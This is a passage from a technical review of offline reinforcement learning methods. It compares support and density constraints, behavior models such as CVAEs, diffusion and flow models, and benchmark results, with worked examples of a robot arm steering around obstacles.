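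*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model instead. Its method, Selecting from Behavior Candidates (SfBC), draws a set of candidate actions and samples one with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled Q-value. A large scale makes the choice nearly greedy, and a scale of zero reproduces the behavior model. The diffusion version beat CVAE and Gaussian versions in most of the paper's tests, especially on mixed data, where a Gaussian averages separate modes. Across six AntMaze datasets, SfBC averaged about 74, against 24 for BCQ. SfBC also trains its critic using planning along logged trajectories, so the difference isn't due to the sampler alone.

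Diffusion models also generate samples outside the data distribution. In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) fitted them to simple two-dimensional datasets and found many outliers when the denoising network was a plain multilayer perceptron. Larger batches and a bigger network improved the fit, but many outliers remained. A residual network with layer normalization produced fewer. On D4RL, increasing the number of candidate actions $N$ lowered the total score with the plain network, especially in AntMaze. With the better network, increasing $N$ improved the locomotion scores and had little effect on the AntMaze scores. The number of candidates an agent can safely consider therefore depends on the sampler.

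IDQL also trains its critic, taken from IQL, on logged actions only, and uses the diffusion model only when the agent acts. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues report that training took 60 minutes, compared with 785 for SfBC, which has to sample actions for its value targets. They also found that taking the highest-valued candidate worked better than drawing one by weight, probably because a weighted draw sometimes picks a poor action.

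### Choosing the code instead of sampling it

Random sampling seldom produces actions that are rare in the dataset. In *PLAS*, Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) trained a policy to choose the CVAE's code directly. A frozen decoder turns the code into an action, and training moves the policy toward codes whose actions have high Q-values. By default, each component of the code must stay within two standard deviations of zero, where most of the codes used in training lie. The policy can consistently choose any action the decoder produces from codes in that range, even if the action is rare in the dataset. PLAS therefore approximates a support constraint without estimating a density.

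For the arm, suppose the code has one component and an ideal decoder maps larger codes to larger velocities, matching the proportions in the operators' actions. Codes below 0.52 produce passes on the left, codes from 0.52 to 2.33 produce passes on the right, and codes above 2.33 produce slips. The limit of 2 excludes every slip and removes only the outer edges of the two routes. This works because the slips lie at the end of the range. If a rare action lay between the two routes, its codes would form a narrow strip well inside the limit, and the policy could choose it every time. A real decoder creates such a strip by mistake. Its output changes continuously with the code, so to get from a velocity of −0.5 to one of 0.5 it must pass through 0, which sends the arm into the bottle. Random sampling would rarely hit the strip, but a policy that searches for high Q-values can repeatedly choose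 it if the critic overrates it.

On medium-expert data, PLAS scored 111.0 on Hopper and 96.6 on HalfCheetah, compared with 62.7 and 64.7 for BCQ. On medium Hopper data, BCQ scored higher, with 54.5 to PLAS's 32.9. Zhou and colleagues also trained a physical robot to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth, using about 7,000 logged steps and five expert episodes. PLAS came close to the expert, while BCQ did about as well as imitation learning.

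They then added an optional perturbation to see what happens when actions leave the decoder's range. A shift of up to 0.1 raised the score on medium Walker2d data from 44.6 to 66.9 but lowered it on medium Hopper data from 32.9 to 17.5. With a shift of up to 0.2, the Hopper score fell to 2.5. These are averages over only three seeds, but the size of the Hopper drop suggests the critic's estimates can become useless a short distance from the data.

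Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, replaced the CVAE with a flow-matching decoder, a network that carries a random code to an action along a learned velocity field. The codes come from a ball, so a policy that stays inside the ball satisfies the support constraint as long as the decoder is accurate. In a small navigation task this was not enough. A policy trained only to maximize the Q-value became almost deterministic and settled on a false peak, which left the agents stuck at a wall. Rewarding the policy for entropy, or randomness, smoothed the critic and got the agents around the wall. For a fixed critic, the optimal distribution of codes $z$ inside the ball is then

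$$\pi(z \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,z)/\alpha\big),$$

where $Q(s,z)$ is the value of the decoded action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the paper's standard setting, a code worth 0.1 more is about 2.7 times as likely.

This formula makes the action probabilities depend on the logged frequencies again. Codes spread evenly over the ball decode to the behavior policy, so reweighting them gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. This is the distribution that SfBC samples from, and it is a KL density constraint on Han and colleagues' scale. If passing on the right is worth 0.1 more than passing on the left, the arm would go right only about 53 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues present the entropy term as separate from any pull toward the behavior policy, citing similar success on one cube task when they trained the decoder from an uneven distribution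 over the same ball.

With one set of method-specific settings, LASER reached at least 95 percent of the best method's success rate in 34 of 40 OGBench comparisons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LASER inherits any out-of-distribution actions the decoder produces.

### Freezing the actor

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested IDQL's separation of actor and critic more widely in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used six OGBench environments with five tasks each and gave the agent a goal as an extra input. They trained a flow-matching actor for a million steps to imitate the data, then froze it. A separately trained critic then ranked the actor's proposed actions at each decision.

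With the IQL critic, average success over the 30 tasks was 68.5 percent, compared with 47.9 percent when the actor trained on the critic's values. Imitation alone averaged about 14 percent. A plain Q-learning critic, with no protection against OOD actions, still averaged about 61.5 percent. Lin and colleagues explain that the critic only has to rank the proposals correctly. Overestimating all of them by 9.9 would not change the choice. However, the plain critic scored 0 on three of the five humanoid maze tasks.

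Most of the gain on a light puzzle came from reranking, which also helps jointly trained actors. The usual IQL actor succeeded 32.0 percent of the time, and 71.6 percent when the critic chose among four of its proposals. The frozen actor reached 78.2 percent with sixteen proposals, but the difference of about 7 points is within the variation between runs. Lin and colleagues instead credit the gain to breaking the loop in which an actor drifts toward overrated actions, and they measured such drift in jointly trained actors.

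The average for the IQL critic also benefits from tuning. Lin and colleagues chose $N$ for each task from six values between 1 and 32 according to success in the simulator, a practice Fu and colleagues had warned about. On a task with two cubes, success was 5.3 percent with one candidate, 77.1 percent with four and 62.4 percent with 32. On three of the five large AntMaze tasks the best $N$ was 1, so ranking candidates with the critic did not improve success. The frozen actor with the IQL critic averaged 34 percent in that environment, while contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains its critic to identify which states follow from an action, reached 88 percent with a jointly trained actor.

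Reranking also adds computation to every decision. With 32 candidates, the cube agent needed about 40 times as much computation as imitation, but it processed the candidates in parallel, so the delay rose only from 0.31 to 0.44 milliseconds. A much larger actor may leave less spare capacity for processing candidates in parallel.

Lin and colleagues name coverage as the main limitation, since the critic can't select an action that the actor never proposes. Raising $N$, the number of candidates, helps only up to a point, because a larger sample is also more likely to include actions whose values the critic overestimates. If good actions make up 0.1 percent of the actor's samples and overestimated ones make up 1 percent, a hundred candidates have a less than 10 percent chance of including a good action and a 63 percent chance of including an overestimated one.

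## Penalizing actions by their estimated behavior density

A behavior model can also guide an actor that is free to output any action. Training then penalizes the actor for actions that look unlike the logged ones. The agent needs the model only during training, and the actor can learn a good action that the model would rarely generate. How well this works depends on what the penalty measures.

### Penalties on divergence

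The earliest versions compare the whole learned policy with the behavior policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is a measure of difference and $\alpha$ is its weight. If $D$ is the KL divergence, this is a soft density constraint. Suppose the operators take ten different actions equally often in some state, and one of the ten is clearly the best. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$ from the operators, about 2.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A budget of 1 nat forbids this policy and allows the best action at most about 69 percent of the time. A support threshold of 5 percent admits it, because the operators took the action 10 percent of the time.

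If the best action earns 1 and the others earn 0, the operators average 0.1 and the policy with the 1-nat limit can average at most 0.69. This maximum depends on how well the operators did. Mao and colleagues extend this dependence to whole episodes by proving a bound on the gain over the behavior policy. Their bound holds if the KL divergence is limited in either direction, or if the total variation is suitably limited. A log can therefore contain the best action in every state and still be of limited use under a density constraint, if the operators usually chose other actions.

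### BEAR and the search for a support measure

Kumar and colleagues made a similar objection in 2019. If the behavior policy is close to uniform, they argued, a density constraint makes the learned policy act almost at random, even when the data would be enough to learn a good one. Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), tries to restrict which actions the policy takes without restricting how often it takes them. It draws a few actions from the actor and a few from a behavior model, and compares the two sets by their sampled *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

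$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = K_{\text{actor}} + K_{\text{model}} - 2K_{\text{cross}}.$$

Each term averages a kernel $k(x,y)$, such as $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert/\sigma)$, over pairs of actions. The kernel is 1 for identical actions and falls with distance. $K_{\text{cross}}$ pairs every action from the actor with every action from the model, so it lowers the MMD more when the two sets are closer together. Each of the other two terms pairs actions within one set, including each action with itself, and measures how tightly that set clusters. BEAR maximizes the Q-value while trying to keep the average MMD over states below 0.05, and it raises the penalty's weight whenever the average exceeds that limit.

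With unlimited samples, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it would be another density constraint. The argument that it matches support relies on small samples. In a simulation, Kumar and colleagues measured the MMD between a set of samples from a bell curve and two others, one drawn from the same curve and one spread evenly over its main range. With up to about ten samples, the evenly spread set was slightly closer to the first set than the one from the same curve was. Widening the spread beyond that range increased the distance. They concluded that a few samples are not enough to show a distribution's shape but are enough to detect actions outside its support. In their tests, four samples worked slightly better than ten. MMD also performed better than KL on medium-quality Hopper and Walker2d data, although KL sometimes learned faster on HalfCheetah.

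However, the kernel measures distance, and an unsupported action can lie between supported ones. In the bottle example, with $\sigma = 10$, one of the widths that BEAR used, the squared MMD between the operators' velocities and those of a policy that always goes left at −0.6 is about 0.02. It is 0.11 for always going right at 0.6 and 0.07 for always driving straight into the bottle. The penalty is therefore lower for driving into the bottle than for going right, which operators do 29 percent of the time.

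### Comparing the divergences

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested BEAR's components one at a time in a common framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor-critic). The experiments used four simulated robots, with five datasets for each. Each dataset contained a million transitions collected by a partly trained policy, and the kind of noise added to the policy varied between datasets. With BEAR's recommended limit on MMD, the adaptive penalty weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty, and a fixed weight performed slightly better than the adaptive one.

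The same study compared MMD with two ways of estimating the KL divergence and with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. No measure was consistently better, and brief trials of two measures designed to match support showed no clear benefit either. Tuning mattered more than the choice of measure, and reusing MMD's best settings for KL made KL look worse than it was. Kumar and colleagues had found MMD ahead even after tuning the KL penalty separately, so the two studies disagree. The BRAC study suggests that noise in the operators' actions mostly increases the variety of states rather than the variety of actions in any one state, in which case a support constraint would offer little extra freedom.

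BRAC also compared two places to put the penalty. The objective above penalizes only the actor. The alternative includes the penalty in the critic's target as well:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(Q(s',a') - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big).$$

Backups then carry the penalty to earlier actions, so the agent also learns to avoid states in which it would later depart from the logged behavior. This version did slightly better in most cases with all four measures, but it was a little more sensitive to its settings.

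### SPOT's penalty on log density

*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* derives a penalty from the support threshold itself. The method, SPOT, starts from a backup that considers only supported actions:

$$\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, \pi_\beta(a'\mid s') > \epsilon} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Repeating this backup converges to $Q^*_\epsilon$, the best values that supported actions can achieve. If the restriction to supported actions changes a single backup of the true optimal values by at most $\kappa$, then $Q^*_\epsilon$ falls short of those values by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$.

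The best supported policy takes the highest-valued action in the allowed set. An actor that outputs one action $\pi(s)$ per state should therefore solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\,Q(s,\pi(s)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_s\, \log \pi_\beta(\pi(s)\mid s) > \log\epsilon.$$

This sets a separate constraint for every state, and a continuous problem has infinitely many. SPOT relaxes the minimum to an average over logged states:

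$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\beta(\pi(s)\mid s)\big] > \log\epsilon.$$

The relaxed problem is solvable, but it allows common actions in some states to offset unsupported actions in others. With a threshold of 0.1, an actor that picks actions with density 3.5 in nine states out of ten can pick an action with density $10^{-14}$ in the tenth and still satisfy the constraint.

Turning the constraint into a penalty with weight $\lambda$ gives the loss

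$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lambda \log \pi_\beta(\pi(s)\mid s)\big].$$

The threshold has dropped out. In its place, $\lambda$ sets how much extra value the actor demands before it accepts a rarer action.

The behavior density is still unknown, so SPOT first trains a CVAE on the log. For an encoder $q$ that assigns codes $z$ to actions, and a standard normal distribution $p(z)$ over codes, the model's density satisfies

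$$\log p(a\mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid a,s)}\big[\log p(a\mid z,s)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;=:\; \ell(s,a).$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder recovers the action from its codes, and the KL term measures how much the distribution of those codes differs from the normal distribution. The bound is exact only if the encoder matches the model's true distribution of codes for that action. If an action's bound is above a threshold, its log density under the model is too, so a loose bound can only make actions look rarer than the model implies. Averaging over several codes inside the logarithm tightens the bound, but this did not improve results in the paper's tests, so SPOT uses a single code.

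The final loss replaces $\log\pi_\beta$ with the bound and divides the Q-values by $\bar Q$, their average size in the batch, so that one $\lambda$ suits tasks with different reward scales:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\bar Q} - \lambda\,\ell(s,\pi(s))\right].$$

Replacing the CVAE with a Gaussian made SPOT perform worse, especially on medium-expert and AntMaze data. SPOT worked in AntMaze when built on TD3, an actor-critic method that adds random noise to the actions in the critic's targets, which averages an action's overestimated value with the values of nearby actions. Versions built on soft actor-critic performed poorly there because of extrapolation error, so the density penalty was not enough by itself.

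A trained SPOT actor chooses actions without the CVAE or the critic, in less than half the time BCQ takes. The penalty is also easy to relax if the agent can later act in the environment. In the SPOT experiments, $\lambda$ fell gradually to a fifth of its starting value over a million online steps. On one of the large AntMaze datasets, SPOT's success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.8 percent, and IQL's rose from 40.4 to 73.4 percent.

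### Stopping the penalty at the threshold

In the ten-action example, SPOT's penalty is the same for all ten actions, so the actor can always take the best one. When actions differ in frequency, their penalties differ even if all of them are well supported. At the bottle, the penalty for going right is $\lambda\ln(3.5/1.45)$, or $0.88\lambda$, higher than the penalty for going left.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a possible consequence of this in a grid task where an agent can move only right or down and earns a reward only if it follows one zigzag path to the goal. The behavior policy takes the correct action less and less often along the path. Given a million logged steps, BRAC's policy reproduced this decline. SPOT chose the correct action while it was fairly common, then switched to the wrong one. For example, if the correct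 action's value is 1 higher and $\lambda$ is 0.5, SPOT's loss favors the wrong action once the behavior policy takes the correct one less than 12 percent of the time.

The paper's own method, OSC, instead maximizes the total probability that the learned policy gives to supported actions. That produces a penalty with only two levels:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[-Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big(\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s) > \log\epsilon\big)\Big].$$

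The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for supported actions and 0 for others. This step function has no useful gradient, so OSC replaces it with a steep sigmoid. OSC estimates the log density from a diffusion model's denoising loss. On medium-quality Hopper data, OSC scored 100.9 and SPOT scored 86.0.

With a step penalty, a small error in the estimated density near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off. The penalty also never exceeds $\lambda$, so an unsupported action can still score highest if the critic overestimates its value by more than $\lambda$. By contrast, SPOT's penalty keeps growing as the density falls.

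Relying on a threshold makes more sense when the density estimate is more accurate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the CVAE's bound with the exact density of a normalizing flow. Their method, CPED, trains the flow partly by maximum likelihood and partly against a second network trained to distinguish generated actions from logged ones. The actor then maximizes the Q-value over actions whose density exceeds a threshold, set to the mean likelihood of the training batch.

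This threshold is strict. The operators' actions at the bottle have an average density of about 2.9, so a threshold at that level would exclude every pass on the right, where the density is 1.45. A real batch mixes many states, but a threshold at the average still excludes some logged actions whenever densities vary. On the medium Hopper data, CPED scored 100.1, well above SPOT, but on the medium-expert data it scored 95.3 to SPOT's 99.3. Zhang and colleagues also weakened the penalty in steps during training, which improved returns on most locomotion tasks, so the exact density does not account for the whole gain.

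### Density thresholds in the critic

Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the threshold to correct the critic. Their behavior model is a flow that carries random noise $z$ to an action along a velocity field $v$. They chose it partly because a diffusion model's density bound barely separated four clusters of actions in their test. The flow's log density comes from adding up how much the field spreads nearby points apart along the way:

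$$\log\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s) = \log p_0(z) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(a_u;\,s,u)\,du,$$

where $a_u$ is the position at time $u$ and $p_0$ is the density of the noise. Each action the actor proposes then gets a weight

$$w(s,a) = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)/\epsilon\big),$$

and the critic's loss includes the term $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[w(s,a)\,Q(s,a)]$, which pushes down the values of low-density actions. If the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, an action at or above the threshold receives an ordinary backup. Below it, the backup is lower by $\alpha\,w\,\pi/(2\pi_\beta)$, which grows without limit as the true density approaches zero. The actor also has its own penalty for moving away from the action that the behavior model produces from the same noise.

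Chae and colleagues set $\epsilon$ in two ways. In AntMaze, it is the lowest density of any logged action, so the critic penalizes only actions with a lower density than every logged action. On the locomotion tasks, $\epsilon$ is the density of the logged action in the same state. If that action is a pass on the left, a pass on the right gets a weight of $1 - 1.45/3.5$, or about 0.59, so the weight again depends on how often each action appears in the log.

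Without the critic's penalty, the method reduces to an existing one, flow Q-learning. Average success over 50 OGBench tasks was 60.3 percent with the penalty and 43.6 percent for flow Q-learning. Chae and colleagues also drew up to 50 candidate actions from the actor and executed the one with the highest Q-value. As the number of candidates grew, returns fell when the critic had no penalty and stayed level when it had one. The penalty thus helps with the problem that Ghasemipour and colleagues ran into when they raised $N$.

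### When one weight has to serve every state

Many logs are *heteroskedastic*, meaning that behavior varies much more in some states than in others. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them bad. A good policy would copy the drivers closely at the light but copy only the good ways of merging.

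A single penalty weight cannot let the policy favor the best action in a broad state and also keep it from taking rare, overrated actions in a narrow one. With a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. Suppose the best action in the broad, ten-action state is worth 0.1 more than the rest. For the policy to take it 90 percent of the time, $\alpha$ must be about 0.023 or less. Now suppose that in a narrow state the operators take one action 99.9 percent of the time and the critic overrates the alternative by 0.5. Keeping the alternative below 1 percent requires an $\alpha$ of at least 0.22, and at that weight the policy takes the best action in the broad state only 15 percent of the time. A support threshold of 5 percent allows the best action in the broad state and excludes the overrated one in the narrow state.

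Singh and colleagues built a grid maze with the same conflict. In the logged data, the agent heads for the goal in narrow hallways but wanders in wide rooms. They tested CQL, which lowers the values of actions the policy favors relative to the values of logged actions, and advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the logged actions, giving better ones more weight. With strong constraints, both methods produced policies that copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms, while with weaker constraints the policies hit the hallway walls.

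To measure the problem, they define the *differential concentrability* of a policy:

$$C^\pi_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2\sim d^\pi}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\,\right].$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy visits, and $\mu(s)$ is how often a state occurs in the log. $C^\pi_{\text{diff}}$ is large if the policy must depart from the log much more in some states than in others, particularly in rarely logged ones. It can be small even for a policy that departs a great deal, if it does so equally in every state. In their theorem, the user limits how much worse than the behavior policy the learned policy may be. A larger $C^\pi_{\text{diff}}$ then requires a larger penalty weight, which reduces the largest improvement the theorem allows. This holds even for the best single weight.

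Their remedy is ReDS (reweighting distribution constraints to support), which they apply to CQL. In a table of values, one round of CQL lowers each backed-up value by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

ReDS trains an additional policy $\rho$ to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that have poor estimated values. It then pushes down the values of an equal mixture of $\pi$ and $\rho$, so the reduction becomes

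$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s) + \rho(a\mid s)}{2\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

In the ten-action state, a policy that always takes the best action has $\pi/\pi_\beta = 10$. CQL therefore lowers that action's value by $9\alpha$ and raises the other nine by $\alpha$, a disadvantage of $10\alpha$ for the best action. If $\rho$ spreads evenly over the other nine, ReDS lowers the best action by $4\alpha$ and raises the others by $0.44\alpha$, which shrinks the disadvantage to $4.4\alpha$. ReDS is only an approximate support constraint because it still penalizes the policy for concentrating on one supported action. For unsupported actions, the reduction in value still grows without limit as $\pi_\beta$ approaches zero.

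ReDS reached the goal in 80 percent of attempts in the grid maze. Singh and colleagues also collected new AntMaze logs in which either the noise or the preferred direction varied by region. Their practical measure of heteroskedasticity was the standard deviation, across states, of the divergence between a CQL policy and the log.

| Task and log | Spread of divergence | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
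| AntMaze medium, noisy | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| AntMaze large, noisy | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| AntMaze medium, biased | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| AntMaze large, biased | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Robot arm, sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm, sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS gained most where the spread was largest. It also beat CQL in aggregate on ten Atari games with logs from two or five policies. The AntMaze scores come from three seeds. In both the maze and robot tests, Singh and colleagues used the simulator to pick each method's best checkpoint. BEAR scored 0 on all four AntMaze logs, even though it aims for a support constraint.

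On D4RL's locomotion data, ReDS did about as well as existing methods. The spread in two of D4RL's AntMaze datasets was only 2. Singh and colleagues argue that benchmarks of this kind do not need a constraint that varies by state. That would also explain why matching support showed no advantage in the BRAC comparison, since each dataset there came mostly from one policy with the same noise in every state.

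## When the log mixes several ways of acting

People often do the same job in different ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a cup that some demonstrators grasp by the handle and others by the rim. Both grasps work, but their average may not. Any behavior model with a single peak has this problem, and so do the policies and detectors that rely on it.

In this example, a wide box replaces the arm's bottle. Half of the operators steer left around it and half steer right. Their velocities are normally distributed around −0.8 for left and 0.8 for right, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a velocity of 0, the arm hits the box.

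### Why the fit lands in the gap

A policy that outputs a single action $c$ and trains on squared error minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \big(\mathbb{E}[a]-c\big)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on $c$, so the loss is lowest when the output is the mean, 0, which makes the arm hit the box. The loss there is 0.65. Always passing cleanly on the right at 0.8 has a loss of 1.29, about twice as high, because half of the logged actions are then 1.6 away.

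Maximum likelihood gives a Gaussian behavior model the mean and standard deviation of the logged actions, which are 0 and $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.81$.

| Velocity | True density | Density of the fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, into the box | 0.00000000000005 | 0.49 |
| −0.8 or 0.8, the cluster centers | 2.0 | 0.30 |

About 54 percent of this model's samples fall between −0.6 and 0.6, where only 2 percent of the operators' actions lie. A larger log would not change the fit, because the error comes from the shape of the model.

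Giving better actions more weight, as advantage-weighted regression does, moves the mean but may leave it in the gap between the clusters. If passes on the right get 2.7 times the weight of passes on the left, the mean is 0.37. The ratio has to reach seven before the mean is within 0.2 of the right cluster's center. Weighted regression is popular because it trains only on logged actions, but Chen and colleagues point out that a Gaussian policy trained this way can still choose unlogged ones. In their task, a car starts midway between two endpoints and earns the reward at either, but under policies with a single peak it tended to stay where it started.

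### The two directions of the KL divergence

Maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the *forward* KL divergence from the data distribution $p$ to the model $q$. Swapping the two gives the *reverse* KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,da, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\,da.$$

As *f-GAIL* (2020) explains, the forward version weights the mismatch by the data and the reverse version weights it by the model. They rank two candidate models of the box example in opposite order:

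| Gaussian model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.81 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.1 | 63.3 | 0.7 |

The narrow model gives almost no probability to passes on the left, which are 16 of its standard deviations away. Half of the log consists of such passes, so the forward divergence is huge. The reverse divergence is averaged only over actions the model itself takes. All of those are passes on the right, where the log's density is half the model's, so the reverse divergence is $\ln 2$. A Gaussian on the left cluster would have the same reverse divergence, so which of the two training produces depends on its starting point, unless a value estimate is used to choose between them.

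*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) found the same split in experiments. Learners that minimized the forward KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence landed between the demonstrators' modes, while those that minimized the reverse KL settled on one mode. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the model is too simple for the data, a condition that *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) makes explicit.

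The KL penalties on an actor described earlier use the reverse direction, which should let a Gaussian actor settle safely on one route if the penalty uses an accurate density of the operators' actions. That density usually comes from a behavior model fitted by maximum likelihood. If that model is a Gaussian, it has already averaged the routes, and the penalty pulls the actor toward the box.

### One model, two failures

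Suppose a detector uses the fitted Gaussian's density as its score, with a threshold that flags 1 percent of logged actions. It then accepts every velocity between −1.03 and 1.03, including the ones that hit the box. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the density is highest at 0 and any threshold that accepts the clusters also accepts the whole gap between them. A convex hull drawn around the logged actions would cover the gap too.

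In the gap, a penalty on log density is worse than no detector. Under this Gaussian, SPOT's penalty with weight $\lambda$ is $0.49\lambda$ smaller for steering at 0 than for steering at 0.8. The same model therefore pushes the policy toward the box and classifies the collision as ordinary behavior.

Reverse KL would not fix the detector. A policy needs only one good route, but a detector that learned only the passes on the right would flag every pass on the left, half of the log.

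### Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

The Gaussian version of SPOT in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* is a direct test, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The summed scores were:

| D4RL datasets | Gaussian | CVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert locomotion (3) | 263 | 298 |
| Medium and medium-replay locomotion (6) | 478 | 475 |
| AntMaze (6) | 296 | 360 |

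In the locomotion tasks, all of the Gaussian version's drop in score comes from the medium-expert data, which mix two policies. On the medium Hopper data, which come from a single policy, the Gaussian version did better, scoring 96.6 against 86.0. Mode averaging would produce this pattern, but the result is noisy. More than half of the medium-expert drop comes from Hopper, where the Gaussian version's scores had a standard deviation of about 22 across five seeds.

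Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and made the policy itself a diffusion model. Their method, Diffusion-QL, adds a value term to the usual denoising loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

The first term keeps the policy's samples close to the logged actions across all of the log's clusters, and the second shifts the samples toward the clusters with higher estimated values.

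A simple example illustrates Diffusion-QL with a single decision and two-dimensional actions. The logged actions formed four clusters, each 0.8 from the center and with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without rewards, a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood spread across all four clusters and the space between them. A CVAE also placed many samples between clusters, and a Gaussian fitted with MMD, the measure BEAR uses, gathered near the empty center. The diffusion model reproduced the four clusters. When the clusters earned different rewards, Diffusion-QL converged on the best one, while TD3+BC, BCQ and BEAR settled on worse actions. With too few denoising steps, the diffusion model failed to separate the clusters, but it needed fewer steps once the value term favored one of them.

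Mode averaging explains the results on larger tasks less well. In the scores that Wang and colleagues list alongside DOSER's, Diffusion-QL averages 88.0 on nine locomotion datasets, and TD3+BC, whose imitation term is a squared error, averages 75.3. If mode averaging were the main cause, the gap should be widest on mixed data, but Diffusion-QL gains 38 points in total on the three single-policy medium datasets and only 19 on the three mixed medium-expert ones. The methods differ in more than policy class, so this comparison can't isolate the cause, but something other than separate modes must account for part of the gain.

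### Why CVAEs still blur modes

A CVAE can represent several modes in principle, since different codes can decode to different routes. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, show how its training loss can prevent this. A weight $\beta$ sets how much the KL term in that loss counts against the reconstruction error. On average, the KL term splits into two parts:

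$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big) = I(A;Z\mid S) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big).$$

The first part is the information that the code carries about the action beyond what the state determines. The second is the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes for the logged actions and the distribution used to sample codes. The code must carry at least $\ln K$ nats to tell $K$ equally common modes apart without error, and each nat adds $\beta$ to the loss.

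In the box example, a code that identifies the cluster lowers the squared error from 0.65 to 0.01 but adds a penalty of at least $0.69\beta$. When $\beta$ is above about 0.92, the penalty exceeds the reduction in error. From about 1.3 upward, the loss is lowest when the decoder ignores the code and outputs the mean, so the CVAE averages the actions, as plain regression does. These thresholds depend on the scale of the actions and on how the loss counts errors. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, a widely used method for imitating robot demonstrations, has a default $\beta$ of 10, and conclude that this probably yields policies with one mode.

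A small weight preserves the modes but allows more of the mismatch that Ghasemipour and colleagues blamed for the CVAE's poor samples in EMaQ.

### What diffusion and flow models change

Diffusion and flow policies have no such latent code to constrain, but if their map from noise to action is continuous, some noise must produce actions between the clusters, as with the decoder in PLAS. How much of the noise does this depends on how steep the map can be.

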